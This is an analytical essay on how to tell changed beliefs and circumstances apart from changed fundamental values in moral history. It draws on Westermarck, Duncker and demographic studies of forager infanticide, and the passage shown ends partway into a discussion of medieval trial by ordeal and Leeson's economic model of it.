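# Separating changed beliefs and circumstances from changed fundamental values in moral history

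## How a change of practice can hide unchanged values

Moral history is the study of what people in different times and places have approved, tolerated and condemned. Foragers, people who live mainly by hunting and gathering, have killed some of their newborns. Medieval courts tried suspects with hot iron, and some families still kill daughters for the sake of honor. Societies with the same values can differ in practices like these because one has different beliefs about the world, has less food, or punishes people who don't take part. The practices may also differ because people care about different things, or care less about the same things.

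Which explanation fits a given case is a descriptive question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates descriptive moral relativism from a metaethical thesis. Descriptive moral relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals and that these disagreements matter more than the agreements. The metaethical thesis is that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to a group. Someone could accept the descriptive thesis and still hold that one of the disagreeing societies is mistaken. What the foragers and the judges valued is likewise a separate question from whether they were right or deserve blame.

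### The terms, with an example

Two mothers live on the same street. One lets her nine-year-old walk to school alone, and the other drives hers and thinks her neighbor negligent. Both care about their child's safety for its own sake, so it is a *fundamental value*, which philosophers also call a terminal value. "It is wrong to let a child of nine walk alone" is a *derived judgment*, because it follows from that value only when combined with beliefs about traffic and strangers. A *factual belief* is any belief about how the world is, true or false, so the term includes beliefs about gods, witches and the afterlife. A judge who hangs someone as a witch for killing by magic may therefore be applying an ordinary value against murder.

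The mothers may agree about the traffic and still act differently because one has a car and starts work at ten, while the other has no car and starts at eight. Their *circumstances* are the options they have and the drawbacks of each. In the historical cases, the circumstances that matter most are food, medicine, contraception, courts and police. Circumstances also include *incentives*, which come from how other people respond. A mother faces an incentive if the neighbors gossip about any mother whose child walks, or report her to the police. Other incentives include punishment and effects on reputation or marriage prospects.

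So far the two women need not differ in values, but they might. Both may prize safety and independence, yet one may be willing to give up a great deal of her child's independence for a little more safety. They would then differ in *weight*, which is how much one value counts against another when the two conflict. They might also differ over who has *moral standing*, which a person has when others count that person's interests as mattering in their own right. The mother who drives may speed past other people's children without a thought for them because they have little moral standing in her eyes. The *residual difference* is whatever still divides the two mothers' judgments after an observer has allowed for their beliefs and circumstances.

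### A simple model

The people who kept up the practices in question mostly expected them to prevent some harm. Let p be the chance, as they saw it, that the act would prevent the harm. Let w be the weight they gave to that harm, and c the weighted cost of the act, given the alternatives at hand. They approve of the act when

p × w > c

For the mother who drives, w is the weight of an accident, p is her estimate of the chance that driving prevents one, and c is the lost morning and lost independence.

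Because p is a belief, it can be wrong. *Subjectivism*, a Gifford lecture, notes that people often approve of things that cause more pain than pleasure, such as a declaration of war, because they expect the opposite. The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Westermarck (1932), in *Ethical Relativity*, explained human sacrifice in a similar way. Communities offered victims before a battle, during a siege, or to end an epidemic, famine or drought, because they believed that a god wanted a life and would otherwise take many. Westermarck called the practice, as a rule, "a method of life-insurance", and thought it hardly more cruel than compelling thousands of men to die on a battlefield for their country. A modern reader can give the lives of a besieged city exactly the weight that its inhabitants gave them and still recoil from the sacrifice, because the modern reader's p is zero.

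An observer who sees only a society's act cannot tell which values led to it. Suppose a society approves a remedy when p, the probability it gives the remedy of working, multiplied by the weight it gives the harm, exceeds c, and let c be 5. A confident society with a p of 0.9 and a weight of 10 gets 9. A fearful society with a p of only 0.1 and a weight of 90 also gets 9. Both approve by the same margin, although the fearful society gives the harm nine times as much weight and has far less confidence in the remedy. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which more than one set of hidden quantities fits the observations and more observations of the same kind do not help. The observer can infer even less than the example implies, since any pair with a product above 5 would have led to the same act.

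Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose the confident society gives up the practice. Its belief may have fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, lowering the product from 9 to 4. The belief may have held while the weight fell from 10 to 5, giving a product of 4.5. Or both may have stayed the same while c rose from 5 to 10 because a better alternative had become available. If a chronicler records only that the practice stopped, readers can't tell which of these changes happened.

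The cost term, c, is also ambiguous because it combines circumstances with moral standing. Suppose an act does 20 units of harm to its victim. If people count the victim's interests at a quarter of their own, c is 5. But c is also 5 if they count the victim's interests fully and the victim would have lost 15 of the 20 units anyway, as an old person might when a starving band can no longer feed them.

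We could tell the confident society from the fearful one if both came to hold the same belief. If both put the chance at 0.2, the confident society's product falls to 2 and it gives the practice up, while the fearful society's product rises to 18 and it carries on with more conviction than before. Halving p in each society would not distinguish them, because both products would drop to 4.5 and both societies would stop. The most informative comparisons are therefore between people who agree on the facts, and such people are hard to find.

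The model is meant to keep the possible explanations apart, not to suggest that a village elder actually multiplies. Its weakness is that a person who holds that some acts are out of the question, however much harm they would prevent, fits into it only if c is larger than any product could be.

### Where the distinction came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Westermarck as an important early bridge from anthropology to philosophy, and much of what he brought to philosophy was the distinction between differences of fact and differences of value. He had surveyed the customs of many peoples in *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08), and in *Ethical Relativity* he asked what followed from their variety. Believers in objective moral truth usually replied that people also disagree about nature, yet nobody concludes that nature contains no facts. Westermarck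 answered that whether moral disagreement counts against objective moral truth depends on why people disagree.

Westermarck conceded to his opponents that much of the variety in moral practice came from differences in circumstances and religious belief. Many peoples had killed or abandoned parents worn out with age or disease, and nomadic hunters did so most commonly. The old could not keep up on the march, and when food ran short it seemed more reasonable that they should die than the young and vigorous. The old people themselves commonly approved, and some insisted. Religious belief affected how societies treated suicide. Pagan Rome had no statute against an ordinary citizen's suicide, whereas Christian authorities came to treat suicide as the worst form of murder. Westermarck attributed this mainly to the doctrine that a person who commits suicide defies God in the last minute of life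 and, as Thomas Aquinas argued, has no time left to repent. That belief can explain the Church's severity without assuming that it cared less about desperate people.

Westermarck did not think that differences in belief or circumstance could fully explain differences over whom moral rules protect. He observed that small societies forbid homicide, theft and lying much as large ones do, but only against members of the group. In most cases they allow the killing of a stranger, and they often praise it. Athens punished the intentional killing of a citizen with death and confiscation of property, but the intentional killing of a non-citizen only with exile. Churches along the Baltic coast prayed that there would be many shipwrecks, because the inhabitants lived partly off the cargoes. Westermarck attributed the later widening of moral rules to a widening of what he called the altruistic sentiment,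 and rejected the view that reason had caused it. A rule that forbids cheating one's own people but permits cheating foreigners can be impartial if whoever holds it grants foreigners the same license in return, so consistency alone never requires anyone to give it up. He concluded more generally that "very frequently the emotions also differ though the cognitions are the same".

The division is less clean than that sentence suggests. Westermarck himself listed isolation, enmity and suspicion among the things that had narrowed the sentiment, and peaceful contact among those that widened it. Suspicion is at least partly a factual belief, and strangers in a world without police may really be dangerous. Some of what looks like low standing could therefore be fear, though hardly in the case of half-drowned sailors. Isolation affects what people must give up to be kind to foreigners, but over time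 it also seems to affect how much people care about foreigners. Circumstances may thus change c immediately and the values themselves in the long run. The model treats the values as given, so it captures only the immediate effect.

In 1939 the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued against ethical relativism, and Solomon Asch developed his argument in 1952. *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, a 2003 paper by Ragsdale, sets out the reasoning of both. Gestalt psychologists hold that people perceive things as parts of a whole situation, not as separate elements. Duncker argued that when two groups judge a practice differently, the difference between them is basic only if the practice has the same meaning for both. His example was interest on loans. In Biblical times people borrowed out of vital need, and a lender who charged interest was exploiting that need. Under capitalism people borrow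 in order to produce at a profit, and the lender takes a share. Duncker concluded that there were "not two different ethical valuations of usury, but two different meanings of money-lending". Asch similarly held that the relativist must show that people can attach opposed evaluations "to the identical situation".

The usual example is the killing of aging parents, here because of a belief about the afterlife rather than hunger. Suppose a people believes that the dead live forever in the bodily condition they died in. Children who wait until their parents are frail condemn them to be frail forever, so a dutiful son kills his father while the father is still healthy. An outsider sees parricide, but the son is acting out of care for his parents, a value the outsider shares, and he would want his own children to do the same for him.

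Duncker also proposed that meaning and value always vary together, so that no basic differences would remain. This claim goes too far, or is at least very hard to test, because "meaning" is vague enough that a determined defender could find a difference in it wherever two groups judge differently. Ragsdale reports asking people to interpret the values they had ranked, and finding that what one person means by equality when ranking it first is far from what another means when ranking it last. That may be so, but people who dislike equality have a motive to describe it unattractively, and then their valuation would be producing the meaning. A related problem arises when Ragsdale traces the abortion dispute to opposing beliefs about whether the fetus is a fully human being. That belief may be partly factual, but calling someone fully human usually also implies that their interests count, which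 is a claim about moral standing. To know whether values differ, an observer has to establish what each side believes and whose interests it counts, without inferring either from its moral judgment of the practice.

Ginsberg's *On the diversity of morals* (1956) brought this sorting into sociology by listing the sources of moral diversity. Philosophers have since tended to ask which disagreements would survive better information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement radical if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to reach. It gives polygamy as an example of a difference that may not be radical, or even a real disagreement. If societies that accept polygamy and societies that reject it live under different conditions, both verdicts could follow from the same more basic principles. This explanation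 is easy to propose, and the encyclopedia's entry on relativism rightly adds that a critic of descriptive relativism has to show that it is the best one. Existing fieldwork seldom settles this either way, because the anthropologists and historians who gathered it were mostly asking other questions. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi is an exception.

### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence are relevant to all the cases below: the reasons people give for a practice, whether it rises and falls with conditions, whether it persists after beliefs or conditions change, what other people do under similar conditions, and whether insiders dissent or grieve. This is a working list made for this report, not an established protocol, and each kind of evidence can mislead.

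The reasons people give are the most direct evidence about p, and for long-dead societies they may be the only evidence. They can also be evidence about standing. A son who explains that his father could not keep up with the march is citing circumstances, but one who explains that an old man is worth nothing is not. However, people give reasons partly to look good to themselves and others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that self-interest can make people resist a moral view just because it would condemn what they want to do. On some shores, people who seized the goods of castaways said that shipwrecks were punishments from God, so it was impious to show the victims mercy. Perhaps some of them believed this, but it also gave them a justification for keeping the cargo. Observers can distort the evidence too, since an anthropologist with a theory tends to hear the reasons it predicts.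 Stated reasons are therefore the strongest evidence when they are inconvenient to the speaker or when another kind of evidence agrees with them.

A practice that becomes common in famine and rare in plenty is responding to c. Westermarck used this as a check on stated reasons. His sources often named urgent want as the main cause of infanticide, and he took the custom's prevalence among poor tribes and on islands with limited resources as corroboration. This pattern alone doesn't show how much people counted the victim. Suppose p × w is 9 in the earlier example of an act that does 20 units of harm. People who count the victim fully will approve only when the victim would have lost more than 11 of the 20 units anyway, while people who count the victim at half will approve once that loss exceeds 2 units. Both groups' practices follow the food supply, and they differ only in how bad things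 must get before the killing starts. Records of that threshold are scarce, and poor societies also differ from rich ones in much besides poverty.

When a belief collapses and a practice ends with it, the belief was probably sustaining the practice. In 1897, Émile Durkheim thought the milder view of suicide in his day was accidental and would not last, because moral evolution would not reverse a course it had followed for centuries. Westermarck replied that this ignored the religious belief behind the earlier severity. His reply can be tested, since it implies that judgments should soften where the belief weakens. But beliefs and values can change together, as when a conqueror or a missionary brings new versions of both, and then the timing can't separate their effects. Practices that persist are even harder to interpret. Westermarck knew of peoples who kept killing the old after reaching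 some wealth and comfort. He explained this as either a custom surviving from harder times or a humane wish to end lingering misery, and only the wish is a value that the killers held at the time. People may also continue a practice because they fear their neighbors, even after everyone has privately lost faith in it, or they may come to value for its own sake something that began as a means.

Comparing societies is the closest history comes to an experiment. If two peoples have the same food, tools and climate, and only one of them has a practice, then those conditions did not compel it, though the difference may come from beliefs as easily as from values. Westermarck applied this method to attitudes toward homosexuality. He thought some aversion to it was common, but nowhere strong enough by itself to lead to very drastic public measures. He found the greatest abhorrence among Hebrews,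 Christians and Zoroastrians, who all associated homosexuality with infidels, and he concluded that religious belief explained their severity, rather than unusual disgust. The argument is weakened because these cases are not all independent, since Christianity took its view from the Hebrews. Societies constantly borrow from one another, so ten neighboring peoples with the same custom may amount to one observation. Also, no two societies have conditions that match in every respect that might matter.

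Parents who mourn a child they have killed gave that child's life some weight, and something else must have outweighed it, but their grief doesn't show how much weight they gave it. Dissent is evidence that a value which would condemn the practice was already available inside the society, which makes it harder to say that its members lacked the value altogether. Cultures are seldom uniform, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that anthropologists have wrongly treated them as homogeneous and left out dissenting voices. Still, a dissenter may dispute the facts and not the values. A man who says that the sacrifice will not bring rain may still think it would be acceptable if it did. Silence is poor evidence of agreement where objecting was dangerous, especially since the people with the most to object to, newborns and the condemned among them, left almost no testimony.

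## Infanticide among foragers

People rarely kill a newborn in front of strangers, so most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from conversations years later. In *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, the introduction to their 1984 collection of studies, Hrdy and Hausfater warn that some informants recall their own experience while others repeat village hearsay. Demographers get the best figures by asking adults to list every child they or a sister ever had, in birth order, and say what happened to each. Even these lists probably miss some deaths, because a baby who lived for an hour is easy to leave out.

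### How often it happened

The Hiwi of Venezuela lived by hunting and gathering until the late twentieth century. Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007), in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, found that the Hiwi had killed 12 percent of girls and about 3 percent of boys in the first year of life. The sample included only 342 infants, so the boys' figure is based on a few deaths, but a gap of this size between the sexes would rarely arise by chance.

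Kim Hill and Ana Magdalena Hurtado had earlier studied the Aché of Paraguay, who lived in the forest until the 1970s. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) cites their figures for that period, when the Aché killed 14 percent of boys and 23 percent of girls before the age of ten. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the Hiwi, which cover only the first year of life.

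The !Kung of the Kalahari killed far fewer infants. Nancy Howell, who published the first systematic demographic study of a forager people in 1979, put infanticide at about 1 percent of !Kung births, and Hrdy and Hausfater cite her earlier estimate of about 2 percent. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, the women whose marriage and birth histories Bugos and McCarthy recorded had killed more than a third of their newborns.

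The Netsilik Inuit of the Canadian Arctic depended almost entirely on men's hunting and fishing. Quillette's *Burying a Child* repeats a count by the explorer Knud Rasmussen, who asked Netsilik parents about 96 births and learned that they had killed 38 girls. If half the babies were girls, the parents had killed nearly four girls in five. No people could sustain that rate for long without finding wives elsewhere, so the families he asked may have been unusual, or the years may have been unusually bad.

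### Counting missing girls

Many published rates of female infanticide among the Inuit come from censuses rather than parents' reports. Researchers counted the boys and girls in a camp and attributed the shortfall of girls to infanticide. If about as many girls as boys are born, a hypothetical camp with 12 boys and 4 girls is missing 8 of 12 girls, so the inferred rate is 67 percent. Chapman (1980), in *Infanticide and fertility among Eskimos*, notes that researchers had inferred rates of up to 66 percent for some groups from such figures.

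Inferring infanticide from a camp's sex ratio is unreliable. Even with no infanticide, about one in 26 camps with sixteen children would have four girls or fewer by chance, and anyone who surveys many camps and quotes the most lopsided will pick out some of these. A census can also undercount girls because they married younger than boys did. A census taker might count a wife of fourteen as a woman and her unmarried brother of sixteen as a boy. If the invented camp had three such wives, it had seven girls rather than four, and the inferred rate of infanticide falls to 42 percent.

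In *Inuit Sex-Ratio Variation*, Smith and Smith (1994) compared this explanation, ethnographic error, with two others that accept the killings as real. Either Inuit groups were controlling their numbers, or parents were favoring the children who would do most for the family. Smith and Smith thought that miscounting could not explain the whole surplus of boys, and they preferred the explanation based on parents' interests. Schrire and Steiger, who were skeptical of the high rates, calculated in 1974 that a population that killed more than about 8 percent of its girls would eventually die out. But that limit depends heavily on how many children each woman has, and a mother who loses a nursing baby usually conceives again sooner, which makes up for part of the loss.

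Evidence from Alaska also calls for caution about infanticide rates inferred from censuses. *Environment and sex ratios among Alaska Natives* recounts that some observers in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries found more women than men and attributed this to the deaths of hunters. Later counts found more men, which people attributed to the killing of girls. The paper checks that explanation against the demographic data. Men can outnumber women without infanticide if enough women die in childbirth or of disease. Some Inuit parents did kill daughters, as they told Rasmussen, but the census rates are too uncertain to support an argument about how little they valued them.

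### When people did it

Daly and Wilson (1988), in *Homicide*, reviewed ethnographies of sixty societies, not all of them foragers, and found 35 that described the circumstances in which people killed infants. They counted 112 circumstances in all. The most common was that the baby was deformed or very ill (21 societies), followed by adultery by the mother (15), twins (14), an unmarried mother (14), and a birth too soon after the last one or into too large a family (11). Hrdy and Hausfater cite a separate survey by Whiting and colleagues, who found that people in 36 percent of 72 societies killed babies born too soon after an older sibling. The custom was more likely among foragers, who move often, than among herders and farmers.

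Most of these circumstances lower either the baby's chance of living or the help its mother can expect. Sarah Hrdy, an anthropologist who also studied infanticide in monkeys, told the magazine Nautilus that in species where mothers rely on others to help raise offspring, they tend to abandon or kill their young when that help is missing. A count of circumstances can't show what people valued, though. Parents may kill a deformed baby because it would die anyway or because they think a deformed person matters less, and an ethnographer would record the reason as deformity in both cases.

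Some of the entries depend on beliefs. The Lengua of Paraguay thought twins unlucky and generally killed both. The missionary Wilfrid Grubb, whom Quillette quotes, suspected that the superstition had a basis in fact, since a woman who was always on the move could hardly raise two babies at once. But that difficulty would explain killing only one twin, so the belief seems to have caused the second death.

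### One aim, opposite acts

Suppose a mother gives birth while still nursing a two-year-old. She wants as many of her children as possible to survive and counts them equally. The table gives invented figures for the chances of survival under three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Older child, if she nurses only that one | Older child, if she keeps both | Newborn, if she keeps both | Expected survivors if she kills the newborn | Expected survivors if she keeps both |
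|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce milk | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| More milk | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Safe substitute milk | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

When milk is scarce, keeping the newborn lowers the older child's chance of survival by 0.4 and gives the newborn a chance of only 0.3, so the mother kills the newborn. With safe substitute milk, keeping the newborn doesn't reduce the older child's chance, and the expected number of survivors is 1.9 if she keeps both and 0.95 if she doesn't, so the same aim leads her to keep both.

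A second mother values the newborn a quarter as much as the older child. Like the first mother, she kills the newborn when milk is scarce and keeps both children when she has a substitute. The two women differ only in the middle row, where the first mother keeps the baby because 1.25 is more than 0.85. For the second mother, keeping both is worth only 0.65 plus a quarter of 0.60, or 0.80, which is less than 0.85, so she kills the newborn.

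A third mother holds that killing a newborn is forbidden, regardless of how many children are expected to survive. She keeps the baby under all three conditions, even when milk is scarce and keeping it means 0.1 fewer expected survivors. So people can still differ in fundamental values when they agree on the facts and face the same shortage. But all three mothers act alike once they have safe milk, so the behavior of a modern parent who has never faced the choice doesn't show which of them she resembles. A forager who killed a newborn in a hungry year has shown only that she was not like the third mother. Evidence from tolerable years would distinguish the first mother from the second.

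The example also assumes that the mother decides alone, that nobody else will take the baby, and that survival is all she cares about. The first assumption is wrong for many foragers. Aché men and women gathered at births and had a say in what followed. A mother may also be thinking about later children. Bugos and McCarthy found that Ayoreo women became less likely to kill a newborn as they aged, which makes sense if a young woman expects to have another baby in better times and an older woman does not. Hrdy and Hausfater note that the same data would also fit mothers protecting their own quality of life. Evolution could favor either motive if it left more descendants, even if no mother cared about having more descendants for its own sake.

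### Evidence that scarcity mattered

Parents who explain why they killed a newborn mostly cite too little milk, bad timing or a lack of help. An Aché man named Kuchingi told Hill and Hurtado that his mother had killed his younger brother because Kuchingi was still small and others had warned her that she would not have enough milk for him. A Yanomami woman, from an Amazonian people who farm as well as forage, told the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon in tears that she had killed her newborn because it would have competed for milk with a son who was still nursing. A Copper Inuit couple who had decided for the second time in a row not to keep a daughter told the ethnographer Diamond Jenness that the timing was bad and that they expected to have other children.

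These reasons are self-serving, but other evidence supports them. Nomadic mothers have to carry a small child as well as feed it, and Whiting and colleagues found that the killing of closely spaced babies was most common among nomadic peoples. Howell gave a similar explanation for the low rate among the !Kung. !Kung women nurse for years, which suppresses ovulation, so births are far apart and a mother seldom has to choose between two infants.

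People also killed infants in ways that suggest reluctance. Hrdy and Hausfater report that parents rarely wound an unwanted infant, and that some leave it where another family might find it and take it in. Hill and Hurtado describe an Aché burial. A woman named Pirajugi had given birth to a small baby with little hair, which the Aché considered a defect. Her new husband, who was not the father, had walked off with his bow when her labor began. A man told her to bury the child, and added that her husband would leave her if she kept it. An old woman dug the hole. The band then moved on, and women cried softly as they walked. The threat of losing a husband was a serious incentive for a woman who depended on hunters. The crying shows that the baby's death mattered to some of the band, although nobody stopped it.

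If scarcity was the whole reason, infanticide should decline when people settle and can get clinics, animal milk and contraception. The Hiwi are a poor test of this, but they are one of the few groups with numbers. They made peaceful contact with Venezuelans in 1960 and moved to a reservation, where they had some medical treatment. Deaths by violence among infant girls, nearly all of them infanticides, rose from 108 to 148 per thousand a year, while the rate for infant boys fell from 64 to 18. The girls' figures come from only 8 deaths before contact and 12 after, so the rise may be due to chance. Settling also didn't free the Hiwi from scarcity, since ranchers had taken much of their land and the people Hill and colleagues interviewed often complained of hunger.

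Contraception should reduce infanticide more than settlement does, because it prevents births that would force parents to choose whether to keep a newborn. Its separate effect on foragers is hard to measure because it usually reached them together with missionaries who preached against infanticide and police who could punish it.

In rich countries infanticide is rare, but it still seems to rise with hardship. Baek, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Economic Inequality Affect Infanticide Rates?*, studied the 205 killings of infants in South Korean death records from 2003 to 2017. Two quarters after unemployment rose by one percentage point, the infanticide rate was about 1.66 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 2.57). The rate also rose slightly three and four quarters after inequality widened. They found no link with economic growth or with the incomes of the poorest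 tenth and fifth of households, although such links would be expected if poverty alone were the cause. They tested six measures at six delays, and one or two of 36 comparisons will usually look significant by chance. Five quarters after unemployment rose, the effect reversed, so some of the killings may only have happened earlier than they otherwise would have.

South Korea's rate was about 3.3 killings per 100,000 births, against roughly 7,900 among the Hiwi. Even if Korean officials missed nine killings in ten, the Hiwi rate was more than two hundred times as high. But that gap can't measure a difference in values, because a Hiwi mother with an unwanted baby had no formula milk, adoption or courts, all of which exist in South Korea. In *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, Hrgović (2025) argues that poverty and lack of support underlie infanticide, neglect, infant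 deaths and stillbirths, and that health services could reduce all four. He deliberately sets aside what parents think and feel, which may be sensible in planning a health service but leaves open whether a parent who kills rejects the rule against killing or breaks it in desperation.

### Orphans, and the differences between peoples

The Aché killed orphans, and the loss of a mother's milk cannot explain all of those deaths. A six-year-old no longer needs milk, and Aché hunters shared their meat with the whole band, so others could have fed the child. But they were often unwilling to give up some of their own share, perhaps for years, for a child with no parent. Circumstances partly explain this, since a band has no orphanage and no taxes to fund one. Yet if a band kills a child whose father is dead but lets a similar child live when the father is alive, much of the child's protection comes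 from the parent, and the band gives the child's own interests little weight.

Kimbrough and colleagues cite Hill and Hurtado's records of 87 deaths among Aché men aged 15 to 54 in the forest period. Only one of them, a teenager, was killed by a member of his own band. The Aché killed children within the band but seldom killed men, so they were not generally quick to kill one another there. Men can defend themselves and bring in meat, which may account for much of the difference, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with equal standing for children.

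Differences between forager peoples also count against explaining infanticide by scarcity alone. Howell's explanation works for the !Kung, but Hiwi women also had long gaps between births, conceiving only about once every three or four years, and they killed many more babies than the !Kung did. Aché babies were not in unusual danger from disease, which caused only about a fifth of all Aché deaths before contact, compared with 75 to 85 percent among the !Kung and two other forager peoples. Overall infant mortality was also lower among the Aché than among the Hiwi. If bad conditions alone drove infanticide, one would expect less of it among the Aché than was recorded.

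Hill and colleagues think that real cultural differences in violence partly explain the difference in infanticide. Adults were killed at far higher rates among the Aché and the Hiwi than among the African foragers, counting deaths from raids, feuds and attacks by outsiders. But colonial governments had suppressed fighting in Africa before demographers arrived, which may have lowered the African figures. A people long used to killing enemies might find it easier to kill a newborn, or a lack of outside authority might permit both kinds of killing. The second explanation doesn't require a difference in fundamental values, and the comparison can't rule it out.

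### Daughters

Scarcity can explain why parents kill a newborn, but not why they kill girls more often than boys, since a newborn girl needs no more milk than a newborn boy. Among both the Hiwi and the Aché, the rate for girls was about nine percentage points higher than the rate for boys. As a rough guide, the boys' rate reflects killings for reasons unrelated to the child's sex, and the gap reflects some disadvantage of being a girl.

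Girls' disadvantage may come from circumstances. Chapman reports that some Inuit groups believed nursing a girl would delay the mother's next chance of a son, who would grow up to hunt. The belief is largely true, because nursing postpones conception. The Copper Inuit couple also hoped for a son to hunt for them and look after them in old age. Where hunting supplies nearly all the food and nobody else supports the old, parents could love sons and daughters equally and still think they needed a son more.

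*What the Inuit teach us about Gender Equality* offers another explanation based on circumstances. So many Inuit men died while hunting that killing girls kept the numbers of adult men and women about even, and groups with more male deaths killed more girls. But parents gain nothing from balancing the sexes across a whole people, so the explanation also needs a motive for individual parents, such as the risk that a daughter would find no husband.

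If parents want sons only to hunt and to support them, the preference should disappear where parents have pensions and daughters can earn. Douglas Almond, Lena Edlund and Kevin Milligan tested this in *Son Preference and the Persistence of Culture* (2013), using the Canadian censuses of 2001 and 2006. They studied immigrants from South and East Asia, who were descended mostly from farmers and not from recent foragers. Among later births, especially in families that had only daughters so far, they found far more boys than would occur naturally, because some parents had chosen abortion after a test showed the baby was a girl. Birth records from Ontario show a similar surplus of boys among mothers from India and South Korea who already had children.

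So a preference for sons can outlive the conditions that once made sons useful. It may have become a fundamental value, or it may survive on incentives the family brought with it, such as pressure from a husband's parents. The censuses can't separate the two, but in them Almond and his colleagues found no such surplus among Christian and Muslim immigrants, whose religions explicitly forbid infanticide. These parents lived in the same country and under the same pension system as the other immigrants. They may have wanted sons just as much but refused to use the means of ensuring them, as the third mother in the example would. Biologists have suggested that the sex ratio at birth can also vary naturally, but a natural cause is unlikely to follow religion so closely.

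The preference may not last, either. In South Korea about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls in 1990, and by 2007 the ratio was close to normal again. In both years the law forbade doctors to tell parents the sex of a fetus, so the ban's existence can't explain the fall, though stricter enforcement may have contributed.

### The standing of newborns

Many peoples wait before they name a baby. The !Kung wait several days. The Gebusi of New Guinea, who forage and farm, waited about seven months, until the first teeth came through, and the Snanaimuq of the Pacific Northwest waited for years. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft reports that the Gebusi did not think of younger infants as fully human, because they believed that such infants still lacked a full human spirit.

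Taken literally, this is a factual belief. A Gebusi parent could believe that everyone with a human spirit matters equally and that a baby gets its spirit with its teeth, and would then disagree with a modern parent about spirits. Alternatively, the talk of spirits may be a way of saying that a young baby matters less. Knauft thought that the community, where 38 percent of infants died in their first year, seemed to be protecting itself from becoming too attached to them. On that reading, delayed naming is evidence of care, since people would need this protection only if losing a baby would hurt them.

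One can separate these readings by checking whether people treat children differently once they think the children's nature has changed. If killing was acceptable because a newborn had no spirit, it should stop once children are thought to have spirits and names. The Aché went on killing children well past infancy, so a belief that newborns are not yet persons could not have been their whole justification. Belief explains much more about the Beng, West African farmers who bathed their babies several times a day and made jewelry to guard them from witchcraft. But they killed a baby who was born with a tooth, or who walked or talked before the first tooth came, because they believed that otherwise an elder would soon die. In the terms of the model, their p was wrong. But they were also willing to kill a baby to save an elder, and correcting the belief about teeth would not change that.

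Hrdy points out that mothers who kill a newborn often do so before nursing and attachment have begun. That timing is compatible with any belief about spirits, and it suggests that much of a baby's standing came from the bond. Pirajugi's baby seems to have had very little standing, since no woman offered to hold it or man to cut the cord. Each act would have given the child someone with a duty to it, and among the Aché a child without such people was in danger at any age.

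I therefore expect that some of the difference between Aché and modern morality would remain even with plenty of food. Laughlin (1994), in *Pre- and Perinatal Anthropology III*, is right that most societies value and nurture children highly but may not want a particular child. Both are true of the Aché. We can't tell from their figures how far they discounted a newborn's interests, because we would need to know what Aché mothers did in years when both children could have lived.

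## Trial by ordeal

Courts that tried suspects by ordeal relied on the belief that God would reveal guilt or innocence if a priest asked him to. Modern courts reject that belief, whereas foragers who killed a newborn because they thought there was too little milk were often right about the shortage. Ordeals are therefore a good case for seeing how much a factual belief can explain about a strange and painful practice.

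### Hot water, hot iron and cold water

European courts used ordeals most from the ninth century to the thirteenth. In the hot water ordeal, a priest dropped a ring or a stone into a boiling cauldron and the suspect reached in for it. The priest then wrapped and sealed the hand, and inspected it three days later. In the hot iron ordeal, the suspect carried a glowing piece of iron weighing one pound, or three if the charge was grave. In 928 the English king Æthelstan set the distance at nine of the suspect's own feet, in rules that Howland translates in *Ordeals, Compurgation, Excommunication and Interdict*. In the cold water ordeal, officials tied the suspect with a rope and lowered him into a pool. Hincmar of Reims, a ninth-century theologian, explained that the water would reject a liar, so the guilty floated and the innocent sank. He added that the rope let people pull an innocent man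 out before he died.

Judges reserved ordeals for doubtful cases. If a suspect confessed, or reliable witnesses testified against him, the court convicted him without one. If the evidence was weak, the court often let him swear that he was innocent, sometimes with oath-helpers who swore that they believed him. *Ordeals* (2012), by the economist Leeson, cites a twelfth-century English rule that allowed the hot-iron ordeal only where "the naked truth cannot otherwise be explored". A thirteenth-century German rule was much the same.

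The priest's prayers show that the ordeal was meant to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. In a hot water ceremony from Bamberg, he prayed, "Let not the innocent, we beseech Thee, be unjustly condemned", and asked that the guilty not escape by deceit. Before the trial he commanded the suspect to confess if guilty. Modern courts have the same aim, and they also use indirect evidence when nobody saw the crime.

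People who want both to punish the guilty and to spare the innocent can still weigh these aims differently. *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals* (Baldwin, 1961) reports that Azo, who taught Roman law at Bologna around 1205, thought it better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent. Henry II of England was less generous to the accused. His 1166 law, the *Assize of Clarendon* (translated in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook), sent people whom local jurors had accused of robbery, murder or theft to the ordeal of water. Those who passed but had a very bad reputation had to leave the country within eight days. Either Henry did not fully trust the ordeal, or he was willing to exile people he believed God had cleared.

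### Leeson's model

Leeson argues that ordeals could separate the guilty from the innocent because suspects believed in them. In his example, a farmer accuses a neighbor, Frithogar, of stealing an animal. Nobody saw the theft, and the court orders Frithogar to undergo the hot-water ordeal. He can avoid it by confessing or by settling with the farmer. Either would harm him less than a scalded arm and the full penalty for theft.

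If Frithogar is guilty and believes that God will expose him, he declines the ordeal. If he is innocent and believes that God will protect him, he accepts, because declining would mean paying for a theft he didn't commit. When Frithogar agrees to put his arm in the cauldron, the priest infers that he is innocent and makes sure that the water is not hot enough to hurt him. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that guilty and innocent suspects make different choices and so reveal which they are.

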